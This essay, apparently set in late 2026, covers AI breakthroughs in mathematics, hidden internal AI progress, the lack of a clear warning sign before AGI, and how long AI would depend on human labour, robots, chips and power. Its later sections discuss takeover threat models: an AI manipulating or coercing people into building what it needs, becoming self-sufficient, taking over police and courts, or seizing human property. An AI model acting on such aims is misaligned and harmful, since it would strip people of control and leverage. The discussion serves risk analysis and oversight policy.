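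On October 26, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each with at most three variables, can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, the hardest cases with n variables take at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some c above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method that beats every such bound once n is large enough. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, and those results lost their support. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on November 20, 16 months after the olympiad.

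Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, so they were not reacting to the mass release, the refutation or the Riemann proof. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but anyone who had seen the results coming would have lowered their estimate earlier, and these respondents had good reason to pay attention.

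### Who saw it coming

A few people came close to predicting that AI would solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but did not go that far. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI could become a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, and according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he was right. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that could have new insights.

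In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The 277 experts answered in August and September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), about a year before the Navier–Stokes solution. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 works out at about 6% a year. If the experts expected the chance to rise over time, their estimate for the first year must have been even lower. Events with a 6% chance do happen, so the solution does not prove that the experts were badly wrong, but they erred in the same direction as the tournament's forecasters.

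In October, Klainerman called Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible. He argued that mathematics is mainly about discovering concepts, and that proofs are a way of checking them. For example, Niels Abel proved that no general formula can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher using only arithmetic and roots. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, but Évariste Galois explained the result through symmetries, and his theory transformed algebra. On this view, AI might find many proofs like Abel's without producing a theory like Galois's.

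He may be right about what AI has done so far. But this standard is much higher than the one people discussed in 2025, when they doubted that success at school competitions would lead to original proofs. If the standard rises after every success, AI will never seem about to overtake mathematicians.

### Progress inside the companies

Outsiders can't judge systems they haven't seen. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16, with no human input. Until Anthropic published the result, hardly anyone outside the company could have known it had a model capable of this.

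The same release delay hides more progress from the public when progress is faster. Suppose a company uses each new model for three months before releasing it. If ability doubles every year, the public's models are about 84% as capable as the company's best. If it doubles every month, they are an eighth as capable.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. They find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover internal use for AI research or don't specify what companies must measure. They want governments to consider making companies report standard figures to officials and outside auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of efficiency improvements, and incidents involving internal systems. Independent evaluators could also test models before companies use them internally,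 or auditors could work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. Chan and colleagues think the stronger requirements should probably apply only to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or passes some threshold of ability.

Complete secrecy seems unlikely, because showing what they can do helps AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Some already publish figures about their research, but what they publish is incomplete, as was the public version of METR's report on Anthropic. A company whose models were rapidly speeding up its own research might also gain more by keeping them to itself than by selling them. Mandatory reporting would help, but officials and auditors would get the warning first, and the public would hear it only if they passed it on.

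### No fire alarm

Good information is of limited use if people can't agree when to act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time.

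Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm both gives evidence of a fire and lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expected AGI to have no equivalent. There might be many signs that it was close, but people would be able to argue about their meaning until shortly before it arrived.

He also recalls asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered answers, sounding much less sure than when they said AGI was decades away. He took this as a sign that their confidence about AGI did not come from a detailed understanding of what was about to happen.

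Events in 2026 mostly support Yudkowsky's view. On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within days, that colleagues backed him, and that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Klainerman was unconvinced, and thought this might be the start of a moralising movement like climate activism. Even a threshold fixed in advance can be open to interpretation, as Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress was in November.

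People can respond to a possible danger without agreeing that it is imminent. After Coxon's warning, politicians began to discuss aggressive federal oversight, though many mathematicians and AI researchers still doubted that superintelligence was near.

Altman didn't expect one decisive moment either, but he found this reassuring. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he argued that each advance feels manageable when it comes, because "wonders become routine". People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He thought progress was one smooth curve, though it looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back.

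This describes exponential growth well, but not hyperbolic growth, which gives people less and less time to get used to each step. Altman acknowledged in the same essay that the pace would be very different if AI made it possible to do ten years' research in a year or a month. AI took nearly 14 months to get from olympiad gold to Navier–Stokes, and many young mathematicians were already struggling to adjust.

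People can also get used to something without being prepared for it, as most of the students who sat with the calm actors did with the smoke.

### When slow progress is only slow progress

Progress might look slow before a sudden burst, but it would also look slow if no burst were ever going to happen, so quiet years are not a sign that one is coming.

Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a burst within ten years. If it is coming, they think next year has an 80% chance of being slow, and if it isn't, a 95% chance. After a slow year, their probability of a burst should be

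0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

The slow year is slight evidence against a burst, even though the theory of a late burst predicted it. If observers had thought a slow year equally likely with or without a coming burst, it would not have been evidence either way. It would be evidence for a burst only if slow years were more likely before a burst than without one, and then a faster year would be evidence against one. So people who treat METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed as evidence of a coming explosion can't also treat a lack of acceleration as evidence for it.

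A forecast that gives a date is easier to test. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030, so if it hasn't happened by 2031, he will have been wrong, even if the delay fits the idea of a late burst.

On day 20 the lily covers a thousandth of the pond, so someone glancing at the water could easily miss it. Waiting until the lily is obvious would waste most of the remaining time, and so would cutting back lilies in every pond that looks empty. It is more sensible to find the plant and measure it on several days. For AI, this means checking whether the doubling times are getting shorter and how much of the research still depends on people. As Ord showed, such measurements can't show where the curve will end, but they can show whether it is getting steeper now.

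## How long an AI would still need people

Even an indifferent AI has to attend to people while they run its power stations, because it needs enough of them to stay alive and keep working. That need lasts only until AI can supply itself, so the length of takeoff affects both how soon an AI could ignore people and how surprising its arrival might be.

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for that moment. AI is *self-sufficient* if every human could suddenly die and the AIs, with their chips, robots and factories, would go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself.

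An AI that needed people could still treat them badly, as slave owners did the slaves they depended on. Cotra notes that an AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacks.

### What people do for AI today

AI depends on people to mine the very pure quartz that chips start from, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto them. People build the data centres, replace parts that fail and maintain the power grid. An AI also needs a company to own its data centres and sign its electricity contracts, because it can't legally do either in its own name.

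In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how soon machines could take over the work of sustaining AI, and how much of it they could do. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, though nobody has counted. Forty million would be only half a percent of humanity, but those people couldn't do their jobs without farmers and doctors.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, stresses that the work is spread across many places. A robot may do 99% of the job at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work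 because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs, because the danger changes as the number falls. While AI needs tens of millions of people, workers could stop it by refusing to cooperate. If it needed only a few hundred, it could get by with a small group of willing helpers or prisoners. Most people would then have no leverage, even though AI was not yet self-sufficient.

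### What robots can do

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots. The company reported that a humanoid robot running the model succeeded 96% of the time on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved a lot in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory.

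This was a pilot project with one kind of task, and one failure in 25 is a lot for a production line. Less versatile warehouse robots already pick up and move goods with over 99% reliability, as Rivière and Denain found in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026).

General language models are further behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI, had them control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes with a separate program keeping the robot balanced. Astra excelled at walking around packages in a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt. If it succeeded every time on these four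 tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six.

The main trouble was gripping. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without using its fingers.

Whole jobs are even harder. In Robots' Last Exam, a test published on November 28, nine models attempted 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them when it could move a pair of grippers freely through the air, but no model finished any when controlling a robot with a body and two arms, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Fable completed 46 of 80 separate steps when everything was set up in advance.

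Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the problem is the robots' brains or their bodies. Cotra suspects the brains, in which case better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee points to the bodies, because a human hand has many touch sensors and a person can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

An experiment by the company Robocurve offers some support for Cotra's view. Robocurve gave Astra better software for controlling a pair of real robot arms, without changing the arms or the model. Astra's success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. But four minutes is a long time to stand up three bottles, and the task doesn't require a very dexterous hand.

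Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but this may matter less than it seems, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. They thought the main obstacle was *transfer*, a robot's ability to cope with objects and places it hasn't trained on. In February they knew of no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and it is hard to see. Repairing a data centre involves much the same task. The battery maker CATL reports that its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability, but the battery packs they work on are much easier to reach into.

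AI would also need a great many robots. Cotra thinks manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made ten million after ten years. If output doubled every three months, they would reach ten million in three years. But if each robot lasted only a week, making 10,000 a year would keep fewer than 200 working at any time.

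### Chips and electricity

Robots can't expand an AI population without chips and power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects in its World Energy Outlook for 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the data centres planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and that the IEA doesn't expect all of them to be built. The IEA also expects shortages of chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment to last for years.

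Some of the delay is administrative, and better robots wouldn't shorten it. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that planning and regulatory systems are struggling with the number of proposed projects, which delays grid connections and other approvals.

These limits would not stop a software-driven explosion on existing chips, but the AI would still need people to keep those chips running and eventually replace them.

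Once machines could do that work, growth could be very fast. Binder describes a solar power system that could double in weeks, assuming an economy with abundant robot labour. This shows how quickly AI might expand once it no longer needed human workers, but gives little indication of how long it would take to reach that point.

### How takeoff speed changes the answer

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a *software* explosion, AI designs better AI software. In an *AI-technology* explosion, it also designs better chips. In a *full-stack* explosion, AI and robots also expand chip production, including the factories.

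Only a full-stack explosion would directly replace the people AI depends on. A software explosion could produce a superintelligence while people still ran every power station, and its new chip designs would be useless until someone re-equipped a factory to make them. But a software explosion would probably start first, and the resulting AI could then work on robots.

Cotra's measure of takeoff helps to show how long this might take. In Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that AI can do all of human scientists' intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress at the human pace physical technology would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, software improvements alone soon push that number into the hundreds. On the slow view, this acceleration can't happen until machines have automated the whole physical process of making AI. People outside the companies would see this happening,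 but the world would still become unrecognisable within a few years.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives such AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving.

Suppose that self-sufficiency requires 50 years of progress at the old pace. That would take five years if AI made ten years' progress a year, or six months if it made a hundred. But Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots. If ten of the 50 years were construction that AI couldn't speed up, the total would be 14 years at the slower rate and a little over ten at the faster one. So once research is fast enough, the time to self-sufficiency depends mostly on how quickly factories can be built.

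Lee's main examples of slow construction are delivery robots and driverless taxis. He wrote that small robots delivering lunches seemed about to be everywhere, and six years later they still weren't. But the delivery robots earned thin margins, and driverless taxis need regulators' approval to carry the public. Whoever automated chip factories would have much more to gain, because the factories can't keep up with demand. Lee's examples are better evidence that physical machines take time than that they take 50 years.

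An AI might also avoid needing so many robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence could direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way to do without so many robots, but thinks developing it could take decades.

Epoch AI proposes a way to make such disagreements more precise. Researchers would choose a technology, specify the number of AIs, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimate how long they would need to develop it. Engineers have sometimes done this kind of analysis well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. A similar study of robot-run chip factories would be especially useful.

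A slow takeoff would make people useful to AIs for longer, but a superintelligence might never need them. If AI reached human level in 2028, a fast takeoff might make it superintelligent in 2029 and self-sufficient in 2031, so a superintelligence would depend on people for two years. In a slow takeoff, AI might become self-sufficient in 2036 and superintelligent in 2037. Less capable AIs would need people for eight years, but by the time a superintelligence existed, AIs would already be able to run their own industry without people.

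### Would trade keep people useful?

People might keep their jobs even after AI could do everything better. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel of ten people. Seven of them expected AGI by 2030, but eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over ten years. She found this puzzling. A standard economic argument, which David Ricardo made in 1817, shows how both predictions could be true.

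Suppose that in an hour an AI-controlled robot can either design 100 parts or check ten machines, while a person can either design one part or check two machines. The robot is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each machine it checks, while the person gives up only half a design. Economists say the person has a *comparative advantage* in checking machines.

If the person spends five hours checking ten machines, the AI saves an hour, in which it can produce 100 more designs. The person could have produced only five designs in those five hours. Any payment worth between five and 100 designs therefore makes both better off, and this would still be true if the AI were a thousand times better at everything.

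The argument assumes that people will be there whether or not the AI trades with them. It compares trading with people to leaving them alone, and leaves out the option of using their land and energy for something else. An AI with no concern for people would gain from keeping someone around only if what they produced was worth more than the land, energy and oversight they took up.

The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm produces very roughly ten watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so 2,000 square metres would supply 20 kilowatts. If a robot and the chips that control it use one kilowatt, that is enough for 20 robots. Together they could check 200 machines an hour, while the person checks two.

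Supervising people could alone cancel the gain. The person's five hours of work save the AI one hour, so if the AI had to spend an hour looking for mistakes or sabotage, it might as well have checked the machines itself.

Good robots wouldn't immediately make people worthless to an AI. While robots and chips are scarce, clearing a farm wouldn't produce more robots, so the AI would do better to employ the farmer. That changes when machines can multiply until they run short of land and energy. The value of human labour to an AI therefore depends on how long machines remain scarce, which depends on how fast factories can grow.

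Something similar happened to horses. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines and railways arrived. Horses still did the ploughing and short journeys that these machines did badly. After the petrol engine arrived, the number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept working, but that wage became too low to pay for their feed.

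### Law, ownership and habit

People have some protections that horses did not. People own the land, the power stations and the companies that make AI, and could live on income from this property even if nobody wanted their labour. If the legal system protected their property, an AI would also have to get a farmer to accept an offer before replacing the farm with solar panels, even if the panels were worth more.

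This works only if someone enforces the law against the AI. People enforce it now, and an AI that needs electricity has good reason to obey them. If AIs took over the police, the armed forces and the courts, property rights would depend on whether those AIs cared about the law or still had something to lose by breaking it.

Hanson has argued that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that seizing people's property could undermine the laws that protected the AIs' own. Working people don't rob the retired, even though the retired do no work. This is a good argument if the same laws cover everyone and an exception for humans would be hard to limit to humans. But European settlers respected one another's land titles for centuries while taking land from the people who already lived there.

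Habit could preserve some human jobs, since customers may want a human doctor and companies are slow to reorganise. It would do much less to protect the jobs that keep AI running. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry doesn't deal mainly with the public, and its companies already automate whatever they can.

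People could use their leverage while they still have it. For example, they could refuse to let machines run the last essential chip factories until there was a reliable way to check an AI's goals. But each company and country would gain by automating before its rivals, and Cotra expects them to race.
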